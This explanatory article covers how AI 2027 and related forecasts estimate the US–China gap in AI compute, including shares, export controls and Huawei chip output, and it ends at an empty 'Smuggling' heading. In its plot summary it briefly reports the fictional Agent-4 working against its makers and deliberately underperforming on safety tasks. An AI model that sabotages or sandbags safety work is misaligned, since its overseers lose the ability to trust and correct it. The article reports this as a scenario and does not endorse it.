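# The US–China compute gap in AGI scenario forecasts and wargames

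## What AGI scenarios are and why they count chips

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, though companies and researchers define it differently. An AGI scenario is a dated narrative of how such AI might arrive and what companies and governments would do about it. Unlike an ordinary forecast, which attaches a probability to one event, a scenario describes a single course of events with dates and quantities, so it is nearly certain to be wrong somewhere. For example, ten independent steps that are each 80% likely have only about an 11% chance of all coming true.

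The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote the scenario with the forecaster Eli Lifland, the policy advocate Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who specializes in chip production. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote their text to make it readable. The authors worked forward one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the result and started again, with comments from over 100 people. To encourage public debate, they offer $2,500 for a good rival scenario. Kokotajlo had written one earlier scenario, in August 2021, which got many things wrong but correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips.

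In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland accepts that vague statements are more likely to be true, but argues that specific hypotheses are worth working through even when any one of them is unlikely. Chips are a good example because an author who has to describe March 2027 must decide how many chips each side has by then, and a reader can dispute the number.

A tabletop exercise is a wargame in which people play governments, companies or AI systems and a facilitator decides the results. Armed forces use such games to think about possible wars, such as one over Taiwan. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour version for 8 to 14 players, which the group has run more than 30 times. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have played it, as have congressional staffers and journalists. The game starts in the scenario's April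 2027, just after an American company has built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The designers chose that month because they think it is the last one for which their prediction is anywhere near robust. After that, governments in the scenario start to consider extreme moves, and the players have to decide what those moves are.

### Compute, shares and lags

Compute here means the computing power of chips suited to training advanced AI models and running them to produce answers, which is called inference. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the hardware supplement to the scenario, counts only chips at least about a quarter as efficient as Nvidia's H100, which excludes ordinary phones and laptops.

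The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and it has become the standard unit for measuring AI computing power. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the processing performance of one H100. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100e because each can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. The comparison uses chip specifications, and real performance can differ.

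In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e. For Nvidia, the largest supplier, Epoch AI's *Methodology* splits the company's reported quarterly revenue by chip model and converts it to chip counts using estimated prices. In most of the resulting ranges, the high end is about twice the low end. A dispute over a couple of percentage points in a country's share may therefore be smaller than the error in the count.

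A national share is the fraction of the world's AI compute that a country's companies and state own or use. The share a country owns can differ from the share it uses, because companies can rent chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the compute it tracked at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on that list because they have mostly rented their chips from companies on it. Chinese firms can likewise rent chips in Malaysia that belong to someone else. A project share is the fraction of the world's compute that a single AI developer can use, whoever owns it.

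A hypothetical example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose the world has 20 million H100e, of which companies in country A own and use 12 million and companies in country B own and use 3 million. The national shares are 60% and 15%, a gap of 4 to 1. If four companies split A's chips equally, each has 3 million H100e, a project share of 15%. If B's government gives two thirds of B's chips to one developer, that developer has 2 million, or 10%, so the gap between the leading projects is only 1.5 to 1.

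The capability lag is the amount of time by which one side's best models trail the other's. If A's best model first passes a hard test in January and B's first passes it in July, the lag is six months. B could steal A's newest model in August and cut the lag to almost nothing without gaining any chips.

### Why chips can be counted and denied

Anyone who obtains a dataset or an algorithm can copy it at almost no cost, but a chip does one user's work at a time, and very few firms can make an advanced one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-center GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. (Dean put its share of all AI compute lower, at about 60%, mostly because Google designs its own chips.) Nvidia relies on other companies to manufacture its designs. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90%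 of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds those machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory packed close to the processor. SK Hynix supplies about 60% of it, and the other two main makers are Samsung and Micron. The buildings that house the chips are hard to hide, although a determined owner could put a cluster underground or inside another industrial site. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Because there are so few sellers and the buildings are so large, outsiders can roughly count the chips.

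The same bottlenecks let a government withhold chips. In October 2022 the United States prohibited the sale to Chinese organizations of the chips most relevant to AI, and restricted the equipment and software for making them. It updated the rules a year later and still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could get around the ban by renting chips, so in mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule on remote access through data centers in third countries. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing. Within two weeks Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping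 servers to all of those countries except Brazil, according to a Financial Times report carried in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The controls have never fully cut off China's access, and critics worry that they push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Others reply that China was already trying to do so long before 2022.

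### The plot of AI 2027 and its dates

The story opens in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is building the world's largest data centers and training models to do AI research, so that each one speeds up work on the next. In mid-2026 China, with about 12% of the world's compute and models some six months behind, begins to merge its AI companies into one effort under the fictional DeepCent, with a giant data center at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2, which are the numbers needed to run it. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, which is better than the best human programmers. By September it has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research, and 300,000 copies of it make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Signs appear that Agent-4 is working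 against its makers. On some safety tasks it does better when testers add random noise to it, as though it had been using part of its ability to spoil the work. DeepCent is two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, the government places its own people on a committee that oversees OpenBrain, and the committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The story then splits into a "slowdown" ending and a "race" ending.

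The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely for AGI. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were later. The two can differ widely, since someone may think 2027 is the most likely year and still think AGI will probably arrive after it. When the scenario was published, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, that the others' medians ranged from the later 2020s to the early 2030s, and that readers might treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Many readers missed or never saw the distinction, and in November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to the scenario to prevent misunderstandings.

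The forecasts have since moved in both directions. In July 2025 the authors made their median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

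The largest jump came on November 10, 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They mean roughly AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human team in the world without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected these advances soonest, had given only even odds that the AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

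An estimate from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, did the most to change the minds of Lifland and colleagues. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario. They rely heavily on this number even though it is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and even the most aggressive version of the team's own model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. But they also ran several simple extrapolations, some from different data such as Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI now does, and these point to dates between mid-2027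 and mid-2028.

If they are right, the date affects the compute gap. Chip production expands slowly, so an AI researcher that arrives in 2027 would run largely on chips that companies have already installed or ordered, and China would have little time to build up its own supply.

### From a chip count to a choice

*AI 2027* uses chip counts to work out how fast each country's leading AI project advances. China's national share of compute limits how much any Chinese developer can have. Each project's share then depends on how far its country pools its companies' chips. DeepCent makes up some ground here, because by August 2027 it has almost all of China's compute, while OpenBrain still shares America's with its rivals. A larger share lets a project run more experiments and more copies of the AI that designs them, which speeds up its research. DeepCent moves at about half of OpenBrain's pace,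 mainly because it has less compute.

Theft, by contrast, shrinks China's lag without changing how many chips either side has. Chinese spies take less than two hours to steal a model that DeepCent had not managed to build itself. An error in the estimate of China's chips therefore need not produce a proportional error in the lag. A China with twice the chips might be much closer behind, or hardly closer at all if it can steal whatever it lacks. In October, the committee sees only the resulting two-month lead and must judge whether it is long enough to stop and examine Agent-4 or so short that OpenBrain has to keep racing.

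## How AI 2027 estimates China's share of world compute

In *AI 2027*, China has 12% of world compute in mid-2026. This figure comes from a supplement by Romeo Dean, who first forecasts total world compute, mostly from the expansion plans of Taiwanese and South Korean factories, and then divides it among companies and countries, including China. The compute projections in *Europe 2031*, a later scenario, also draw heavily on Dean's supplement.

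### The world total

Dean multiplies two annual growth rates, one for chip performance per unit area of silicon and one for the total area of silicon made into AI chips.

Chip performance per unit of area has grown by a factor of about 1.35 a year, a historical trend that Dean takes from Epoch AI and checks against Nvidia's plans. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to be standard by 2027. Rubin should perform six times as many operations per second as an H100 but is about 2.4 times as large, so its performance per unit of area should be 6 ÷ 2.4 = 2.5 times as high. Three years of growth at the historical rate would give nearly the same increase (1.35³ ≈ 2.46).

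Dean bases the estimate of production growth on the scarcest inputs, which are high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Silicon wafers are less scarce. In 2023 AI chips took up at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines, and even if their output doubled every year they would need only about 40% of that capacity by 2027. Suppliers expanded memory and packaging capacity about 2.5-fold in 2024 but then planned to slow to about 1.6-fold a year. Dean expects them to beat their plans and double raw capacity annually, then divides by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make, which gives production growth of about 1.65-fold a year.

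Multiplying the two rates gives 1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.23, which Dean rounds to 2.25. The world had about 10 million H100e in March 2025, and growth of 2.25 times a year would bring that to about 93 million by the end of 2027. Dean's year-by-year table has 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, 18 million at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. The 2027 figure is higher than 93 million partly because the table assumes that AI companies will by then be using their own AI to design more efficient chips.

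Old stockpiles hardly matter when compute grows this fast. Chipmakers produce 60 million of the 100 million H100e in 2027, so China's share at the end of that year depends mostly on how many new chips it can get in 2026 and 2027. Dean expects wafer shortages after 2027 to slow production growth from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year.

### From owners to users

Dean estimates that China's "Big Four" (Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent) owned 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 and the rest of the world owned another 9%, leaving 82% for American companies. The American figures start from Epoch AI's wide ranges for early 2024. Google and Amazon, for example, might each have had between 400,000 and 1.4 million H100 equivalents. Dean takes values near the middle and adds what each company bought in 2024, using spending estimates from the research firm Omdia. Dean tabulates this spending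 for five American companies but not for the Chinese four.

Dean estimates the share of compute that Chinese users have by adding everything the Big Four own to about half of what the rest of the world owns. Much of the latter is in Malaysia and Singapore, where Dean thinks Chinese companies probably use it remotely or smuggle it home. The sum is 9% + 4.5% = 13.5%, which Dean reports as 14%. A third of the Chinese total therefore depends on a guess about who uses data centers in Southeast Asia. The total would be about 11% if Chinese users had a quarter of the rest of the world's compute, and about 16% if they had three quarters.

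By the end of 2027, the Big Four's share falls to 8%. Export controls make chips a little harder to get, but Dean assumes that enforcement stays poor and that Chinese factories produce large numbers of chips about three years behind Nvidia's. The rest of the world's share falls to 5%. The rule that gave 14% for 2024 would now give 8% + 2.5% = 10.5%, but Dean puts Chinese use at around 13% in the body of the forecast and around 12% in the summary. Smuggling might explain the difference. Dean expects it to make China's total "significantly higher" than the Big Four's holdings but doesn't estimate by how much, so the 2027 share is better read as a judgment than as a calculation.

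Only part of China's compute goes toward AGI. Chinese internet companies also need chips to recommend videos and products, for example. Dean first puts the AGI part at 20% in late 2024, or about 3% of world compute (14% × 20%). But the projection for 2027 has China raising that part to 90%, "as opposed to 40%", and its AGI compute growing from 2% to 12% of the world total. The 40% is probably a slip, because it would make the starting share 5.6%, which fits neither the 2% nor the 3%. Using 40% instead of 20% would also double the estimate of China's AGI compute at the end of 2024, from roughly 240,000 to 480,000 H100e.

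The slip does not affect the figure for 2027, because 90% of 13% is about 12% whatever the starting point. But it does affect how sharply China has to change course. Starting from 20%, Chinese AGI developers roughly quadruple their share of world compute in three years, while starting from 40% they only double it. The American figures are also inconsistent. Dean assumes that Elon Musk's xAI uses exactly the compute it owns, but in the forecast it owns 9% of the world's compute in 2027 and uses 12%. A difference of two or three percentage points anywhere in this forecast therefore does not mean much.

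### Smuggled, imported and homemade chips

AI 2027 puts China's stock at 3 million H100e in mid-2026, up from 1.5 million a year earlier. Interpolating between Dean's year-end totals gives a world stock of about 12 million in mid-2025 and 27 million in mid-2026, so China's share is 11–12% at both dates.

Of the 1.5 million H100e that China adds that year, 800,000 (53%) come from 2 million Ascend 910Cs, the best AI chip designed by the Chinese company Huawei at the time. Another 450,000 (30%) come from 60,000 smuggled GB300s, among Nvidia's most powerful products. The remaining 250,000 come from about a million weaker chips, such as the H20, that Nvidia can legally sell to China.

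These conversions are rough. The footnote's figure is 7.5 H100e per GB300, whereas Dean rates the B200, an earlier chip of the same generation, at 2.5 H100e. A GB300 combines two processors, so at Dean's rate it would count as about 5 H100e, which would reduce the smuggled part to 300,000 H100e.

The footnote may err the other way on Huawei's 910C, which it counts as 0.4 H100e. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a study of Huawei's largest AI system by the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, puts the combined performance of 384 of these chips at 300 petaflops (300 million billion operations per second). That is 0.78 petaflops each, compared with about 1 for an H100. Two million 910Cs would then equal nearly 1.6 million H100e, and China's share in mid-2026 would be about 14%. But each 910C contains two large pieces of silicon, called dies, as Epoch AI notes in describing its successor. If the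 AI Futures Project was counting dies, 0.4 is about right, and the two million dies would make only a million finished chips.

A three-year lag also means that a Chinese factory needs more silicon to match an American competitor's compute. Performance per unit of chip area improves 1.35 times a year, so the factory has to process about 2.5 times as much silicon, even before discarding defective chips.

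A total in H100e also doesn't show how well the chips work together. In the scenario, China runs a mix of older, weaker and incompatible chips, many of which cannot use CUDA, the Nvidia software most AI developers rely on. As a result, its training code is slower and crashes more often. The AI Futures Project thinks effort and testing can fix most of this, and in the scenario the stolen Agent-2 does so within about a month. Until then, China's 12% is worth somewhat less than 12% of American-quality compute.

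### Reconciling 8%, 10%, 12% and 15%

Soon after the scenario came out, the AI Futures Project published *Why America Wins*, a post for readers who thought the story underestimated China. The post estimates that the United States had 75% of advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and everyone else 10%. Including this estimate, the group has published at least six different percentages for China.

| Date | China's share | What it covers | In H100e |
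|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 9% | Owned by the Big Four | 0.8 million |
| End of 2024 | 14% | Used by China | 1.2 million |
| 2024, in *Why America Wins* | 15% | Chips that China "had" | 1.3 million |
| Mid-2026, in the story | 12% | China's compute | 3 million |
| End of 2026 | 12–13% | Used by China | 4.8–5.2 million |
| August 2027, in the story | 10% | China's compute | about 8 million |
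| End of 2027 | 8% | Owned by the Big Four | 8 million |
| End of 2027 | 12–13% | Used by China | 12–13 million |

(The row for the end of 2026 applies Dean's "roughly constant" share to the world total for that date.)

Most of the spread comes from whether compute is counted by owner or by user. Dean's figures for 2024 add up to 82% for American companies and 9% for the Big Four when counted by owner, a gap of about 9 to 1. When counted by user, the United States has 68%, China 14% and the rest of the world 18%, a gap of just under 5 to 1. People who accept the same chip counts can therefore reach opposite conclusions about how far behind China is, depending on which ratio they choose.

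The follow-up post's split of 75%, 15% and 10% matches neither count. According to a footnote, a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers is consistent with "this geographical breakdown", so the AI Futures Project may be counting chips by location. Servers that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would then count toward the rest of the world, and chips smuggled into China would count toward China. In any case, China's 15% is close to Dean's 14% for use, and the well-known fivefold gap is roughly the gap in use.

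The 10% figure for August 2027 is harder to explain. The AI Futures Project gives OpenBrain 20% of world compute, all American companies together 70%, and China 10%. But according to a footnote, DeepCent's main site has 5 million H100e, or 60% of China's compute, which implies a national total of 8.3 million. Dean forecasts roughly 70 million worldwide by then, which would put China's share at 12%. By these figures, China's compute has kept pace with the world's, even though its stated share has dropped.

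The most likely reason for the fall from 12% to 10% is that *AI 2027* uses one number for two different things. The same chapter gives 10% as both China's share and the share of DeepCent alone, and in *Why America Wins* the AI Futures Project has China pool "10% of their 15% compute share" in one national effort, meaning 10 of the 15 percentage points. If that is the reason, the fall does not mean that export controls had begun to reduce China's share. How much of its compute China could pool is a separate question, and it affects the race more than these two percentage points do.

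### Would the gap hold until 2027?

*Why America Wins* predicts that the compute gap "is on track to remain the same size" through 2027. It bases this on public reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and on the AI Futures Project's tentative estimate that export controls raise the price of compute for Chinese companies by about 60%.

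If American companies spend four times as much as Chinese companies and each dollar buys 1.6 times as much compute, they acquire 6.4 times as much new compute (4 × 1.6). Their existing stock is only five times as large (75 ÷ 15), so the gap would widen. To hold it at five, they would need to spend only 3.1 times as much as Chinese companies.

The effect on China's share is modest but not trivial. Suppose the world starts with the 75–15–10 split at the end of 2024 and produces as many chips as Dean forecasts, and that the rest of the world takes 10% of each year's output while American and Chinese buyers divide the remainder 6.4 to 1. The ratio of American to Chinese compute then grows from 5 to about 5.7 by the end of 2025 and 6.3 by the end of 2027, and China's share falls from 15% to a little over 12%. Dean's forecast ends at about the same share, though this may be a coincidence. The group's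 figures are easier to reconcile if China's share starts at about 15% and falls to 12% than if it stays at 15% throughout, as the post expects.

Both inputs are too uncertain to settle the matter, though. If the real spending ratio was 3, American companies would acquire 4.8 times as much new compute and the gap would narrow very slightly, and if it was 5, they would acquire 8 times as much. The 60% compares Chinese costs with what Chinese companies would pay without controls, which is not quite the same as what American companies pay. A count of a Chinese company's chip purchases might also leave out money it spends on renting servers in Malaysia. The AI Futures Project expects Chinese cost efficiency to get worse if the United States closes loopholes and China has to rely more on its own factories, which would widen the gap further.

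Dean's projection for 2025 is also hard to reconcile with a steady Chinese share. In it, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI spend $213 billion on AI servers and gain 9.7 million H100e, out of a world output of 11 million. That leaves 1.3 million for everybody else. China would need about a million of these to have 12% of the world total at the end of the year. That would leave the remainder for Oracle, CoreWeave and every buyer in Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia, which together owned 27% of the world's compute a year earlier. Either the five American companies get fewer chips than Dean projects, or the shares of several other buyers fall sharply, and China's could easily be one of them.

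In the post's prediction, the AI Futures Project assumes that the United States keeps enforcing its export controls badly and that China keeps smuggling chips about as successfully as before. It also expects that a lack of electricity will not hold back American data centers by 2027 or 2028, although China has far more power to spare. It thinks the American lead would be larger and last into the late 2030s if the controls were strictly enforced.

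### The CloudMatrix objection

On April 10, 2025, a week after *AI 2027* came out, Huawei announced CloudMatrix 384, the system SemiAnalysis used to derive its figures for the 910C. It connects 384 of the chips so that each can exchange data directly with every other. Nvidia's comparable system had 72 chips. According to SemiAnalysis, a 910C has only a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, but Huawei more than makes up for this by using five times as many. AI companies need large groups of tightly connected chips to run big reasoning models quickly, and China had no such system of its own before CloudMatrix 384.

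A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* took Huawei's work as a reminder that Dean's section on chip production "basically completely ignores China". This is true of the section, which models TSMC's packaging and SK Hynix's memory and assumes that the rest of the market will follow similar trends. It doesn't cover how many wafers SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can process, how many of its chips are defective, or how much high-bandwidth memory Chinese companies can make.

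Another participant answered that CloudMatrix showed Huawei could design a competitive system, but not whether China could manufacture one. Huawei had imported all the processor dies and memory for the 910C, and had ordered the dies from TSMC through intermediaries because TSMC would not knowingly sell to it. These parts were enough for about 1.1 million chips, equal to some 350,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. At Dean's rate of 2.5 H100e per Blackwell, that is about 875,000 H100e, close to the 800,000 that the story already attributes to Huawei in the year to mid-2026. The commenter who had raised the objection thought this mostly right but still wanted it in the forecast, and reported that friends in South Korea had repeatedly found the omission unserious.

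The AI Futures Project argued that the forecast's estimate of China's compute does include Chinese production, along with smuggling and legal imports. It said Huawei's CloudMatrix did not change the result because the system was about half as cost-efficient as what American companies could buy, and those companies were investing four to five times as much. If that efficiency gap applied to everything Chinese companies acquire, American companies would be acquiring eight to ten times as much new compute, considerably more than the 6.4 times implied by *Why America Wins*. The true ratio should be lower, because Chinese companies also buy and smuggle Nvidia chips.

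The reply is right that Dean counted Chinese chips, but it does not address the complaint about method. Dean never models Chinese factories, so a reader who thinks SMIC will improve faster than expected cannot test how that would change the 12%. If China made an extra 5 million H100e by the end of 2027, its share would rise from 12% to about 16%. Doubling its share to 24% would take almost 16 million extra H100e, or about 20 million chips like the 910C. That is ten times as many as Huawei produces in the story in the year to mid-2026. The omission could therefore make the 2027 estimate wrong by a few percentage points, but probably not by enough to put China level with the United States.

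*Why America Wins* explains that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC lacks ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so its chips perform worse and more of them are defective. If the United States keeps enforcing its export controls as loosely as it did in 2025, the AI Futures Project thinks China may make significant numbers of homegrown chips in the early 2030s. The reply on LessWrong went further and gave China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, when China might have its own extreme ultraviolet machines and American companies might be running short of electricity. The prediction of a lasting fivefold gap therefore depends on AI transforming its own development by 2027 or 2028. If that takes until the 2030s, the AI Futures Project agrees that China will be in a strong position.

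## How the estimate compares with what has happened since

Dean's estimate of the world's total compute has held up well against data that has appeared since April 2025. The estimate of China's share is harder to judge, because published figures for the end of 2025 range from about 5% to 14% depending on what is counted.

### The world total

Dean forecast 18 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then. Fewer were running, because data centers take time to install the chips they buy. About 16 million H100e were in operation if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six. Dean's forecast is therefore lower than the estimate of chips sold but higher than both estimates of chips in operation.

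Dean's estimate came close partly because a starting figure that was too high offset a growth rate that was too low. Dean assumed that the world had 8.5 million H100e at the start of 2025 and expected that stock to double over the year. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled, which implies that it started the year at less than 7 million.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that total computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. The amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If total capacity grows 2.6 times over 2026, chipmakers will have sold about 52 million H100e by the end of the year. If the three-month ratio still holds, about 42 million of those would be running, compared with Dean's forecast of 40 million.

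Dean's forecast was less accurate about who would own the chips. It has xAI gaining 1.3 million H100e in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that xAI had only 600,000 to 700,000 in total at the end of that year.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found that quantitative measures of AI progress had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, but that compute growth was "mostly on pace". The possible exception was the largest training run. The group's best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though it was very unsure because companies rarely disclose such figures. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concerned compute, so the group averaged by category to keep compute from dominating the result. Without that adjustment, the median prediction was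 at 84% of the scenario's pace. The post does not discuss China's share of compute.

### One country, several shares

Epoch AI calculates China's share in two steps. It first estimates the sales of five chip designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. According to *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by You, Somala and Edelman, Huawei's numbers are based on analysts' estimates of how many chips it ships, while Nvidia's are based on reported revenue. Epoch AI then divides the chips among owners, using company disclosures, capital spending, analysts' reports and its own studies of large data centers. It puts all chips bought by customers in mainland China into one category.

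Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. That is well below the 8–9% Dean estimated for the Big Four alone. But Epoch AI's figure leaves out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips designed by Chinese companies other than Huawei.

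The newsletter ChinaTalk tried to include all of these. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria adds up four sources:

| Source of Chinese compute, to the end of 2025 | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips of Chinese design | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
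| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is 14% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide. Without the rented chips, it is 1.8 million, or 9%. In *AI 2027*, China goes from 1.5 million to 3 million H100e between mid-2025 and mid-2026, which implies about 2.2 million at the end of 2025, or 12% of Dean's world total. The scenario's figure is therefore somewhat high for chips inside China and somewhat low for all the chips China uses. Both differences are too small to matter much, given ChinaTalk's range of 9% to 24% of the world total.

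Nick Corvino made a separate estimate for ChinaTalk, based on how much compute China would need to train its models and serve their users. It also came to about 2.8 million H100e, and the two authors did not compare numbers until they had finished. Corvino warns that this method involves more guesswork and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The 10% figure is close to ChinaTalk's 9% for chips inside China. The two shares imply a gap of about 7 to 1, wider than the 5 to 1 that the AI Futures Project expected to last through 2027.

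Studies of known data centers are less useful for China. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's data on AI computing clusters, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China discloses little. The same problem affects *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), whose dataset appears to be the one the AI Futures Project cited for its split of 75%, 15% and 10%.

China's estimated share also depends on the unit. The scenario *Europe 2031* puts China at 11.5% of world compute, while the same ownership data gives 5% in H100e. The scenario's figure is higher because it measures compute in gigawatts of power, and the chips China owns use more than twice as much power for the same performance. An earlier draft of *Europe 2031* reports that the AI Futures Project now assumes China has 11% of compute in 2026 and the United States 87%. The draft compares that 11% with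 the gigawatt figure, so the 11% may not support the original 12%, which was in H100e.

Converting power into H100e also takes some guesswork. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to about 1.7 million H100e, using the specifications of an assumed mix of Nvidia chips. Dean's totals for the same date, 15 gigawatts and 18 million H100e, imply about 830 watts per H100e, which would give OpenAI 2.3 million.

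Chinese officials publish totals in EFLOPS, or billions of billions of operations per second. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the official figure for June 2025 as 788 EFLOPS, measured with 16-bit numbers. An H100 performs about one thousandth of an EFLOPS at that precision, so this is roughly 800,000 H100e. A ChinaTalk reader cited a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590 EFLOPS by the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100e. The increase in six months is larger than Huawei's entire output for 2025, so the two totals probably cover different things. Official totals may also include weaker hardware that Epoch AI ignores and omit smuggled servers, so dividing them by Epoch AI's world total wouldn't give a reliable estimate of China's share.

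### Huawei and the memory shortage

In the year to mid-2026, *AI 2027* has China obtain 800,000 H100e from 2 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips of all types in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, with the 2026 chips totalling 880,000 H100e. Taking half of each year gives about 1.15 million chips, far fewer than in the scenario. But ChinaTalk counts each 910C as 0.77 H100e, nearly twice the scenario's 0.4, so the compute comes to around 700,000 H100e, not far from the scenario's 800,000. This also makes it more likely that the scenario's "2 million" counted dies, not finished chips.

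Chinese designers other than Huawei had made about 200,000 H100e by the end of 2025, according to ChinaTalk. Alibaba's T-Head made the most, about 70,000.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, which puts Huawei's output below 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extreme of the uncertainty range. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire put the share at 5% for 2025, 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027. Huawei's chips are also hard to use. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

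High-bandwidth memory, which Dean did not model separately for China, has turned out to be Huawei's main constraint. SemiAnalysis likewise found that SMIC could make enough processor dies for millions of Huawei chips. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026, and breaks down Huawei's output for the year by the memory it uses:

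| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half use slower memory, similar to the kind in phones and laptops. The chip with this slower memory, the 950PR, has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C, so Huawei designed it for reading a user's prompt, which depends less on memory speed than writing the answer does.

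Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, but from a very low base. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei relied on them alone for high-bandwidth memory, it could make around 1 million H100e a year by 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also used smuggled memory equal to ten times the Chinese supply, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Dean's assumption that China's chips would be about three years behind Nvidia's was roughly right, since Epoch AI puts the lag at three to four years. The expectation that China would make them "in large quantities" now looks too optimistic. Dean has been criticized for ignoring Chinese factories, but modeling their production properly would probably have lowered the estimate of China's share.

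Huawei's own forecast also suggests slower growth than the world's. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company expects its AI chip revenue to grow 60% in 2026, from $7.5 billion to $12 billion. The world's annual additions of compute are growing by about 150%.

### Smuggling

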